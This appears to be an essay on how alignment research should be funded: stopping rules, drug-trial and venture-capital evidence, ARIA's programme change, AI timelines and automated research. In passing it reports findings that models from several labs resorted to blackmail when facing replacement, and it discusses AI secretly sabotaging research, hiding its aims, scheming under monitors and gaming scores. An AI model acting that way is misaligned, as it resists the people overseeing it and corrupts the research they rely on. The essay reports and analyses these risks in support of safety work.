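Kogut and Kulatilaka add in *Real options pricing and organizations* (2004) that organisations invent rules of thumb to counter their biases, because organisations that ignore such investments do badly over time. Adner and Levinthal replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that their critics treat a strategic trade-off as only a problem of implementation.

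They are right that there is a trade-off, but a funder doesn't need to prove failure in order to stop. It only has to find a better use for the money. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of working, and that 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones reach a certain target in time. If the idea misses the target, its chance falls to

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72) = 2.7%.

The failing project might still work, but an untested idea with a 10% chance is now a better bet. Funders can use the same comparison when a team wants to change direction. They end the old project, and the team proposes its new goal in competition with everyone else's ideas. A surprising discovery can still get funding this way, but not automatically.

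### Drug companies with one drug

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied what happens when the people deciding whether to continue a project have a lot to lose by stopping it. They followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, all from publicly traded companies. Some of the companies were mature and had many drugs, while others were small, had not yet developed a drug successfully, and usually had only one or two in progress.

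In their model, a company should start a Phase 2 trial if

pX − I ≥ A,

where p is the chance that the trial succeeds, X is the value of success, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the drug would be worth if the company stopped now. Managers who would lose their jobs, or skills that are useful only on this project, also count a private benefit b from carrying on. They go ahead if pX − I + b ≥ A, so they accept drugs with a lower chance of success. The model therefore predicts that small companies will start more Phase 2 trials and get worse results in them.

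| | Mature companies | All small companies | Small companies with large cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went from Phase 1 to Phase 2 within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Patients whose tumours shrank in Phase 2 | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Went from Phase 2 to Phase 3 within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

If small companies simply had worse drugs, they should have taken fewer of them into Phase 2. Inexperience with trials might explain some of the poor results, but it doesn't easily explain why the companies with the most cash did worst. Small companies with little cash were only slightly more likely than mature ones to start Phase 2, perhaps because they had to persuade investors first. The private benefit b could also represent honest overconfidence, which would lead to the same decisions.

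Large drug companies spent an average of $23.5 million on each Phase 2 trial. At that price, mature companies would have spent about $67 million on Phase 2 trials for each drug that reached Phase 3. The small companies with large cash reserves would have spent about $730 million, because only one of their 31 drugs reached Phase 3.

An alignment organisation built around one idea is in a similar position, and if it receives several years of funding in advance, it doesn't need to persuade anyone. This could become a bigger problem if the expected large influx of AI wealth reaches the field.

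### Managers who can end a grant

Most public funders leave researchers alone after making a grant. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, gives its staff much more control. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, a manager can quickly end a project that isn't making progress. Staff can also shorten or extend a project, or change its budget.

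In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used the agency's internal records to study how staff used these powers. Staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term research results than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. This is consistent with staff cutting the weaker projects, though the cuts may also have hurt the results.

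The study is good evidence that a public agency can manage research actively, but weaker evidence that the agency ends failing projects. This is because extensions also count as changes, and struggling teams tend to ask for more time.

### Investors who made smaller bets

Venture capitalists can stop more easily. A start-up runs out of money unless somebody invests again, so an investor can abandon it by doing nothing. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) studied how investors behaved when early tests became cheaper.

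Until 2006, an internet start-up had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. Amazon then began renting out computing power in small amounts. The researchers compared industries that benefited, such as software and online retail, with industries that didn't, such as drugs and semiconductors. Their data covered 8,961 start-ups that raised their first venture capital between 2002 and 2010.

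An example based on theirs shows why investors fund riskier start-ups when early tests are cheaper. Suppose that once a start-up passes its first test, another $10 million buys a 40% chance of a company worth $100 million. Passing the test is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = $30 million. If reaching and running the test costs $4 million, the start-up is worth funding only if its chance of passing is at least 4/30, or about 13%. If it costs $2 million, a chance of about 7% is enough. Investors can then fund more start-ups that will probably fail, as long as they stop funding the ones that do.

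Investors did roughly this. In the industries that benefited, first investments became about 20% smaller, and the number of start-ups receiving one rose from about 375 a year to over 700. In the other industries it rose only from about 350 to 450. Follow-on investments didn't increase to match, and more of the start-ups failed. But the start-ups that raised a second round had gained nearly 20% more in value than comparable ones in other industries, which suggests that investors were backing long shots rather than just worse companies.

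One drawback was that investors became less likely to take a seat on a start-up's board, even though they were backing younger and less experienced founders. Another was that money shifted, in relative terms, towards ideas that investors could test quickly and away from complex technologies whose early tests cost more and reveal less. Alignment funders who rely on quick tests could likewise neglect theory, or methods that researchers can test only on very large models. With few other backers for the next round, a good project may also run out of money as easily as a bad one.

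### The terms of Resolution's grant

The second part of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution doesn't depend on research results. Resolution says that $108 million is the base and that the other $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. These conditions protect the foundation from giving Resolution more money than it can use, but not from funding an approach that isn't working, because an organisation can hire well and use a lot of computing power while all its research is failing.

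There are reasons to accept such terms. The two sides went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks, and agreeing on research targets would probably have taken longer. A new organisation doing foundational work may not yet know which targets make sense. Resolution is also backing several approaches, so its leaders can drop one without losing their jobs, as managers at a mature drug company can. But they would find it harder to conclude that the whole theory-led programme had failed.

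It would also be hard for anyone else to conclude that Resolution's research is failing. Resolution wants either to make progress or to "find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". This is a reasonable aim, since a clear obstacle would be useful to know about, but it means few results would count as failure. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now. Resolution plans to raise larger sums from several sources once it has demonstrated success, so other funders may not judge its research until then.

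### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, changed its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme midway. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to develop mathematical tools for describing systems and proving them safe, train AI systems to use the tools, and run trials in areas such as energy grids and supply chains. ARIA hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such proofs.

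In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the main phase of the second part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme director, David Dalrymple, explains that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple thought general-purpose models would probably soon be able to use the tools without special training, and that ARIA would therefore more likely than not reject every applicant. When Dalrymple mentioned this, the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and the chief executive agreed.

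ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to the mathematical tools. Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, gives a second reason for the change. She writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

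ARIA also dropped the second phase of the trials. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that progress in AI had falsified the programme's assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Teams already working on trials could finish as planned, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress.

This is a good example of a funder acting quickly on bad news. It helped that Dalrymple could point to outside measurements that no applicant could influence, made by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It also helped that ARIA hadn't chosen the winners yet, so nobody lost a grant. Ending active projects would have been a harder test, but ARIA let those run to their scheduled end.

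The £18 million, about 30% of the budget, also stayed in a programme that had changed its goal. McGrath and colleagues would probably see this as sensible learning, while Adner and Levinthal would probably see it as an example of the problem they describe. The new plan may well be better than the old one, but a stricter funder would have made it compete for the £18 million with ideas from outside the programme.

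### A stopping rule that could work

A funder that wants to stop failing projects should name the result it expects before the work starts. For the $2 million prototype of the imaginary probe, the target could be catching half the lies while flagging at most one innocent conversation in 100,000. The funder should test this on conversations and models the team hasn't seen, so that the team can't tune the probe to the test. A theorist could promise a mathematical model that predicts which of ten new AI models will pick up a trait through subliminal learning.

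The rule also needs a date when funding ends unless somebody renews it, as with a start-up. The date has to give good ideas enough time to reach the target. If only 30% of good ideas could reach it by then, instead of 80%, and 20% of bad ones still did, a miss would tell a funder little. It would lower an idea's chance of working only from 10% to 9%, which is hardly a reason to stop. For open-ended conceptual work, a funder may have to support a researcher for a fixed term and accept that the results will be little help in deciding whether to renew.

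Someone outside the team should judge the result, preferably not the grantmaker who chose the project, since that person may not want to admit a mistake. McGrath and colleagues list this separation among the practices that help organisations end projects, along with public spending limits and minimum targets. GAO describes a US office for clean energy demonstrations that used independent assessments at key points to reduce internal bias. Few people can assess ambitious alignment research, but judging whether a probe met a stated target takes much less expertise than judging whether the idea was promising.

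Another practice on the list is making bad results less threatening. In the drug company model, this means reducing b, the private benefit of carrying on. A funder could promise a team six months' pay to look for a new project if it reports honestly that the old one has failed. That would often cost less than another year of work on the failed idea.

Finally, the funder has to set aside money for the projects that succeed. ARPA-E has a separate programme, SCALEUP, which helps technologies the agency has already funded get from a prototype to a version that people can deploy. In the example of the funder with 40 units, 20 demonstrations leave 20 units to develop one idea. About 15 of the 20 ideas will fail their demonstrations. If the funder gives each of those teams one more unit to keep trying, it will have 5 units left, too few to develop an idea, and its chance of getting a working method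 will fall from 31% to zero. If it keeps the 20 units and no idea passes, it can spend them on the next batch of demonstrations.

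## How deadlines and automated research change the balance

A funder who holds back 20 units to develop an idea that passes also needs enough time to use them. Demonstrating first takes longer than developing immediately, so it is more likely to miss the deadline. AI agents that do research could speed up both stages, but perhaps not equally.

### The 40-unit example with a deadline

In the example, developing two untested approaches gave a 19% chance of a working method. Running 20 demonstrations and then developing one idea that passed gave about 31% (30.7% before rounding), if 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones pass. Now suppose the direct plan always finishes in time, but the staged plan does so only with probability s. The staged plan is better when

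0.307 × s > 0.19,

which means that s must be at least 62%. If the direct plan can also be late, the staged plan needs at least 62% of the direct plan's chance of finishing in time.

| False positive rate | Staged plan's chance of success with no deadline | Chance of finishing in time it needs to match the direct plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, with every good idea passing | 88% | 22% |
| 10% | 46% | 41% |
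| 20% | 31% | 62% |
| 30% | 23% | 83% |
| 38% | 19% | 100% |

Both plans include development, so the deadline matters mainly because the demonstrations add time. Suppose the deadline has the same chance of arriving in every year. If the demonstrations take one year, the staged plan is better unless that yearly chance is above 38%. If they take two years, the threshold falls to 21%. A funder who is short of time should therefore drop slow demonstrations before quick ones, such as the afternoon test of the probe for false alarms.

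### How much time forecasters expect

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of when AGI will arrive, for the research organisation RAND. The central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. The latest large survey of experts gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey from the year before. Some leaders of frontier labs expect AGI within one to four years.

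Individual forecasters are also very unsure. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI soon, gives a 28% chance that AI will match top experts at nearly all mental work before the US presidential term ends in January 2029, and a 35% chance that it will do so in the next term. Forecasts by every method had been moving earlier, so these dates may already be a little late.

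With Kokotajlo's figures, which plan is better depends on how long the demonstrations take. If the direct plan finishes in January 2029, it has a 72% chance of being in time, so its overall chance of success is 0.72 × 19% = 14%. If the 35% is spread evenly over the four-year term, the staged plan's overall chance is about 19% when demonstrations delay it by a year and 11% when they delay it by four. The two plans break even at a delay of about three years. In this example, a year of demonstrations is therefore worth the delay even for someone with fairly short timelines.

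A safety method's deadline can come before these dates, though, because a lab needs the method when it trains or releases the dangerous model.

### Preparing for early and late arrival

Ord wrote in 2014 about when work on a future risk is most valuable. According to *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), Ord's arguments mostly favour setting a course and growing the field early, and working on the problem itself later. Training two researchers this year may achieve more than doing a year of research, if the trainees have time to do their own. Once the risk is near, people also have a better idea of what will be useful. This supports using demonstrations to choose a direction now and leaving most of the development of methods until the models are more familiar.

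Cotton-Barratt adds a reason to do more direct work now. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each person's contribution matters more. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of a hundred, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. A year of research added to 100 years is then worth ten times as much as one added to 1,000. The value of work aimed at early arrival, relative to work aimed at late arrival, is

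(p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early),

where p is the chance of each scenario, n is how well today's work fits it, and r is the total work that people will do on the problem in that scenario.

Cotton-Barratt defined early arrival as within 20 years and late arrival as 20 to 70 years away. With median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the formula gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on late arrival. But the estimates varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 for the last ratio. Under a second model, in which work done today attracts more work later, work on late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two results.

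The formula still works with newer forecasts. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so p_early / p_late is 0.25. If today's work fits both scenarios equally well, work on early arrival is worth more when the late scenario will receive over four times as much total work as the early one. That is easy to imagine, because philanthropic budgets in the field have roughly tripled in a year.

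The two scenarios call for different research. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people preparing for early arrival may need to assume a particular kind of AI and solve the problem for that case. Today that would mean developing usable methods for large language models. If AI arrives late, those methods may be obsolete. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years ago, and recommends less enthusiasm for approaches that depend on the details of today's world.

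He also thinks people who work on AI risk may undervalue slow projects such as foundational research or starting a new field. On his forecast, the chance that AI arrives first reduces the expected value of a five-year project by only about a fifth. This supports starting some slow projects, but not developing a theory that needs 25 years of sequential work.

The best date to plan for may also be different for people than for money. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note from Forethought, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that avoiding an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, partly because society would be better prepared for other dangers, such as extreme concentration of power. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario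 would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

The note concludes that experienced researchers who can start at once may well manage this and should focus on early arrival. It advises funders to aim closer to 2035, because spending tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two would be hard. The note acknowledges that its estimates are guesses, but the practical point seems right, and much of the money from Anthropic's listing won't be available until 2027 anyway.

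### Buying safety knowledge early

Gan models timing inside a lab over an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it is better than top experts at everything. The lab's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab uses 50% of it for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and has a 75% chance of a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats them as assumptions rather than estimates.

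Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger:

danger at any moment = danger without the knowledge × e^(−S).

With 5% of compute devoted to safety, S grows by 0.086 a month, enough to halve the danger about every eight months. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so quadrupling safety compute makes learning only 1.5 times as fast.

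Gan then lets a regulator move compute from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months. The last three plans in the table all reach that limit, and none of them slows capability research.

| Share of compute used for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% until AI has made 30% of the progress, then 5% | 52.1% |
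| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51.0% |

Early knowledge helps more because it protects against all the danger still to come, and three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the progress. Customers also lose less, because early models are weaker and the lab has less compute to serve them with. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the best plan in the table reduces it to 14%.

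This is a good argument for starting safety research early, but it depends on the knowledge lasting. The main version of the model assumes that knowledge gained on early AI models is just as useful on later ones, and the failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 shows that this isn't always so. It also assumes that better AI models make capability research ten times as productive by the end of the period but give safety research no boost. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become at least 3.2 times as productive over the period before it could be better to shift safety compute later relative to the compute customers get. AI agents might well make it that productive.

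Gan also asks what happens if the regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. The model has 13 versions, which differ, for example, in how productive the research is and how well knowledge carries over to stronger models. In the ten versions without capability spillover, the plan fixed without this knowledge had a chance of catastrophe at most 0.15 percentage points higher than the best fixed plan chosen with full knowledge. With spillover, the difference could reach 5.9 points, assuming customers can use all the compute that becomes free at the end. Customers lose less from safety work that also makes models more capable, so a regulator who knew about the spillover could have required more safety work.

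So a lab needn't wait to learn which safety methods work before reserving compute for them, but it should find out early which safety work also improves capabilities. If the danger continues after the 18 months, the fixed plan still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The model also treats all safety research as one activity, so a lab can't use it to decide how much of the compute should go to demonstrations.

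### How good AI agents are at research

AI agents are already very good at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight open-ended problems typical of research at the leading labs. The models designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the models drew conclusions from the results. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. A model that reaches the same score with half the computing time for experiments counts as twice as good.

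By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as good as the experts. The figure for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the recent rate continued for another year, the figure would be 16 times as high. But the trend covers only a short period, and its error range runs from about 5 to 130 times as high.

In alignment, the clearest examples are the two sets of experiments in which agents improved weak-to-strong training and, separately, repaired known failures. The weak-to-strong agents also had a score to improve, but it poorly predicted what would work on a production model.

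Models seem much weaker at choosing what to work on, which *TasteVal* doesn't test. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced safety researchers compare pairs of research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their verdicts. They kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. People found the task hard too, and without the discussion and the selection of pairs, other researchers agreed with the verdicts only 53% of the time.

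There is a similar gap in political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord wondered whether AI progress mostly needs step-by-step improvement, which models at the time might manage, or rare creative ideas, which he thought they hadn't yet shown they could produce. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so there is now less reason for this doubt. But a proof can settle whether a mathematical idea is right, and most alignment ideas have no such test.

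### Why it matters whether people can check the work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that automation is safest where people can tell good work from bad, and divides research into three kinds on that basis. The alignment examples in the table are only illustrations.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | Whether a clear measure improved | Making a jailbreak classifier cheaper to run |
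| Normal science, including mathematics | Whether the results fit the hypothesis, or the proof is correct | Testing whether a probe still works on a new model |
| Conceptual research | Mostly by thinking about it | Deciding what it means for a system to be safe |

People have a good record of judging normal science and a much worse one in fields like philosophy and futurism. Carlsmith would therefore automate a huge amount of the research that experiments or formal proofs can check. Some of that work would improve the checking itself, for example by finding better ways to detect when a model is hiding its aims or to predict how a model will behave on tasks people can't judge. Those methods would make it safer to automate conceptual research.

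The goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith thinks that such an AI is probably much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence would be to build directly, and that it would help with the rest of the work.

The plan depends on results from tasks people can check carrying over to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic because they think human judgement is systematically wrong on some alignment tasks, so errors could go unnoticed even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. For example, if an agent reviewing a safety argument points out a flaw, a person can usually check it, but if the agent reports no flaws, the person may have no way of telling whether it missed one.

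An AI system secretly working against its developers makes this worse, because it could sabotage research or withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith acknowledges this risk and also warns that a lab could have excellent automated researchers but give them too little time or compute.

### What would still be scarce

Automation could change the value of demonstrations in two ways, which the 40-unit example illustrates. If only demonstrations become cheap, people to judge them and money to finish the best ones will be scarce. If development becomes cheap too, funders can try almost everything, and having a wide range of ideas becomes more valuable.

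| What changes | How the funder spends 40 units | Chance of a working method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 demonstrations, then one development | 31% |
| Demonstrations are free | Test ideas once, then develop two that pass | 52% |
| Demonstrations are free | Test ideas twice, then develop two that pass both times | 87% |
| Development costs 2 units instead of 20 | Develop 20 untested ideas | 88% |

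When demonstrations are free, the main benefit comes from testing each idea more thoroughly. The funder can still develop only two ideas, so it gains little from having hundreds that passed once. Somebody also has to check that each idea's second test is independent of its first. If agents ran 1,000 demonstrations, 260 ideas would pass, and only 80 of those would be good. An expert who spent two days checking each of the 260 would need over two years.

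Demonstrations are less necessary when development is cheap, because the funder can find out whether an idea works by building it. A funder with plenty of money and ideas would need, on average, 12.5 demonstrations and 3.25 developments to get one working method, or 10 developments if it skipped demonstrations. Demonstrations therefore save money only if each costs less than about 54% as much as a development. If a development costs 2 units and a demonstration still costs 1, demonstrating first saves almost nothing.

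The number of different ideas would then be the main limit. A funder who can develop every idea it has will find at least one working method 65% of the time with 10 ideas, 88% with 20 and 99% with 40. But extra ideas help little if they all fail for the same reason, so cheap development makes it more valuable to fund ideas that rest on different assumptions, including theoretical ones nobody has demonstrated yet.

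The evidence so far suggests that automation will affect both stages unevenly. Agents are good at improving a score, which is much of the work in development, such as making Anthropic's classifiers cheaper to run or finding a probe design that works on long prompts. Other parts need people or time, such as running a system on real traffic for a month. Developing methods that guard against misuse could soon take little effort, because people can usually recognise when these methods fail. For methods meant to control a deceptive model, agents may produce many impressive demonstrations long before anyone can tell which to trust.

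Faster demonstrations also weaken the argument that there is no time for them. If agents cut the demonstration stage from a year to a month, that extra month would lower the chance of finishing in time by only about 6%, even if the deadline had a 50% chance of arriving in any given year.

Funders can put off some routine experiments that agents will soon do for much less money, if they are willing to risk advanced AI arriving before the experiments are done. They have more reason to pay now for what automated research will need. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to train agents on and few experts to give feedback. Building up both takes time, and so does developing realistic tests that an agent can't pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

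Funders could also decide in advance when to change course. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners choose events that would make them reassess, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or automating more than half of AI research. An alignment funder could use the same events to decide when to move the people it pays from running routine demonstrations to checking AI agents' results.

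## Which work suits labs and which suits outside funders

A lab and a foundation could be right to fund different work even if they agree on all the evidence so far. A lab has the newest models, real users and a commercial reason to finish any method that improves its products. Outside researchers can spend years on an idea with no commercial use, but they often can't test it at scale. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, labs are well placed for research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but have no lasting advantage in many other kinds of research. A lab isn't a neutral judge of what it should leave to others, so it helps to look at what labs have chosen to publish.

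### What three labs published

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also asked how each kind of work could improve each company's reputation, help it comply with regulations and make its products more useful.

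| Area | Papers | Likely effect on the company's products |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirect, through a better understanding of models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Allows use in higher-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Some lessons about how to improve models |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes answers more dependable |
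| Power-seeking | 3 | Could make AI agents less useful |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs | 2 | Unlikely to help current systems |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little |
| Model organisms | 1 | Little |
| Safety when many AI systems interact | 0 | Some, as companies release more agents |

They found no papers on control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

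Commercial incentives explain much of this pattern, but not all of it. Honest answers would make a product more valuable, yet the companies published only three papers on honesty. Anthropic produced 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than commercial pressure. The counts also miss some work. Companies may keep research on robustness secret to avoid helping attackers, and the search missed a DeepMind test of how AI agents cooperate because its title lacked the right keywords.

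Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to stay neglected without outside money: model organisms, safety among many AI systems, and safety by design. A company that builds a deceptive model to study it may alarm the public, encourage regulation and create evidence for a later lawsuit. Since then, Anthropic has paid research fellows to demonstrate similar problems. Some found that models from several labs resorted to blackmail when facing replacement. Others found that subliminal learning survives rigorous filtering of the data, but happens only when both models share the same base model. So Delaney and colleagues seem to have been too pessimistic about demonstrations, at least at one company. Safety by design gets outside money, for example from ARIA and the Alignment Project.

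Who writes evaluation papers matters more than how many there are. A company has a reason to design tests that its own models will pass, and outside testers who depend on its fees have a reason to be lenient. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and philanthropists should support evaluations regardless of how much evaluation work companies do.

### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

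Economists have better evidence that companies neglect slow research. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studied cancer drugs, which usually have to be shown in trials to help patients live longer. This can be shown quickly in patients with advanced cancer, who tend to die soon, but takes longer in patients with early cancer, who may live for decades. In one pair of prostate cancer studies, the trial for advanced disease took 3 years and a private company paid for it, while the trial for early disease took 18 years and the US government paid.

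The economists compared survival times with the number of clinical trials for each type and stage of cancer between 1973 and 2011.

| Patients | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has come back | Very poor | Over 17,000 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | Nearly 12,000 |
| Cancer still in one place | About 70% | Just over 6,000 |
| People who don't yet have cancer (prevention) | Not applicable | Under 500 |

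Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers might simply be harder to treat with drugs, or whether there might be less demand for the treatments, by looking at leukaemias and lymphomas. For these cancers, regulators routinely accept a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a blood cell count that predicts survival. Trials for the less deadly blood cancers therefore needn't take longer, and companies didn't neglect them. According to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, but for other cancers the gains were concentrated among the deadliest.

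According to IFP, a think tank, the study estimates that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research than solid tumours, and that cutting a year from the time to market raises research spending by 7–23%. The 112% alone is weak evidence, because blood cancers could attract more research for other reasons. The absence of the usual pattern of neglect within blood cancers is stronger evidence.

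Governments also have good reason to prefer faster projects, other things being equal, so the economists compared public trials with private ones. Long waits reduced the number of both, but had a significantly larger effect on private trials. All six drugs and vaccines that US regulators had approved for preventing cancer had relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, estimates the harm at 1.07 years of life lost per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, that comes to 890,000 years, worth $89 billion if each year is valued at $100,000.

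The study offers two explanations. One is that a US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before the trials begin. If t is the number of years until the drug goes on sale, and each year counts for δ times as much as the year before, the patent covers this share of the drug's useful life:

1 − δ^(20 − t).

With δ at 0.9, the share is 83% for a drug that takes 3 years and 19% for one that takes 18.

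The other explanation is impatience. Suppose the weight a company gives a project, relative to the weight society gives it, falls by 5% for each year the project takes. An 18-year project takes 15 years longer than a 3-year one, so its relative weight would be 0.95^15 = 46% as large.

Only impatience clearly applies to AI labs, because they don't depend on patents to profit from safety methods. Budish and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the neglect comes from each cause, so nobody can apply their figures to alignment. The analogy also gets weaker if powerful AI is close. When one project takes only 3 years longer than another, the same 5% a year leaves the slower one with 86% of the weight society would give it. On short timelines, a lab may have good reasons to avoid slow work, and outside funders have the same reasons.

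Even so, labs have another reason to underinvest, because they would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Drug companies have a similar reason to underinvest, since they capture only 2–20% of the value their inventions create for society, according to estimates cited by Budish and colleagues.

The study suggests two remedies that do apply to alignment. Funders can pay for slow projects directly and for better early tests. A proxy task that reliably predicted how a method would work on later models would give labs an early signal, as blood counts did for drug companies. The proxy would have to be valid, though, and the agents' 0.97 on weak-to-strong training shows how misleading a score can be.

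### What outside money buys now

Outside funders differ a great deal in how close their projects are to use.

The Alignment Project mostly funds early ideas. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received over 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or roughly one in 13. One team of economists is studying what rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control, and whether a system should sometimes forget what it learns about its users. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method that could make results more predictable. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

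Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, with optional computing credits. OpenAI pays for about a fifth of the fund but says it has no influence over which projects win. This arrangement lets a lab support work it wouldn't do itself, without limiting the choice to projects that suit its products.

Grantees can't count on a second grant. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of grants that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though other academic grants should follow.

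Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* funds organisations rather than experiments. It compares AI with aviation, which has accident investigators, and finance, which has independent auditors, and asks for founders who will provide what markets don't. Their organisations could work at any stage. It also offers a bounty to people who refer successful founders. Separately, Coefficient Giving has given $10 million to help Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

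Much smaller grants can pay for tests on current models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. Taking the imaginary probe from the card game to a current large model cost about the same amount. One suggested experiment is to train a model in defensive computer security and measure how much this helps defenders and how much it helps attackers. Another is to test whether filtering a model's training data makes it less dangerous, or whether it can learn the same skills from the remaining data. The company releases open-weight models, so it would benefit from good answers to these questions.

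The AI Safety Fund supports work that is closer to usable methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million. They include a detector for biological threats and monitors that check AI agents for scheming without access to the model's internals.

Fellowships train newcomers through short research projects, usually with a mentor. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorted the public project lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by research theme. Garg treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. These lists usefully complement counts of lab papers because they include projects that may never lead to a paper. However, they only show what mentors offer and don't measure how well the research works.

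| Funding | Size | Usual stage |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | Theory and first demonstrations |
| Project Tailwind | $200,000 to $2 million at first, possibly $200 million or more later | Any |
| Tinker grants | Up to $50,000 in credits | Demonstrations on current models |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $5 million among 11 projects | Demonstrations and early prototypes |
| Fellowships | A short project | First demonstrations |

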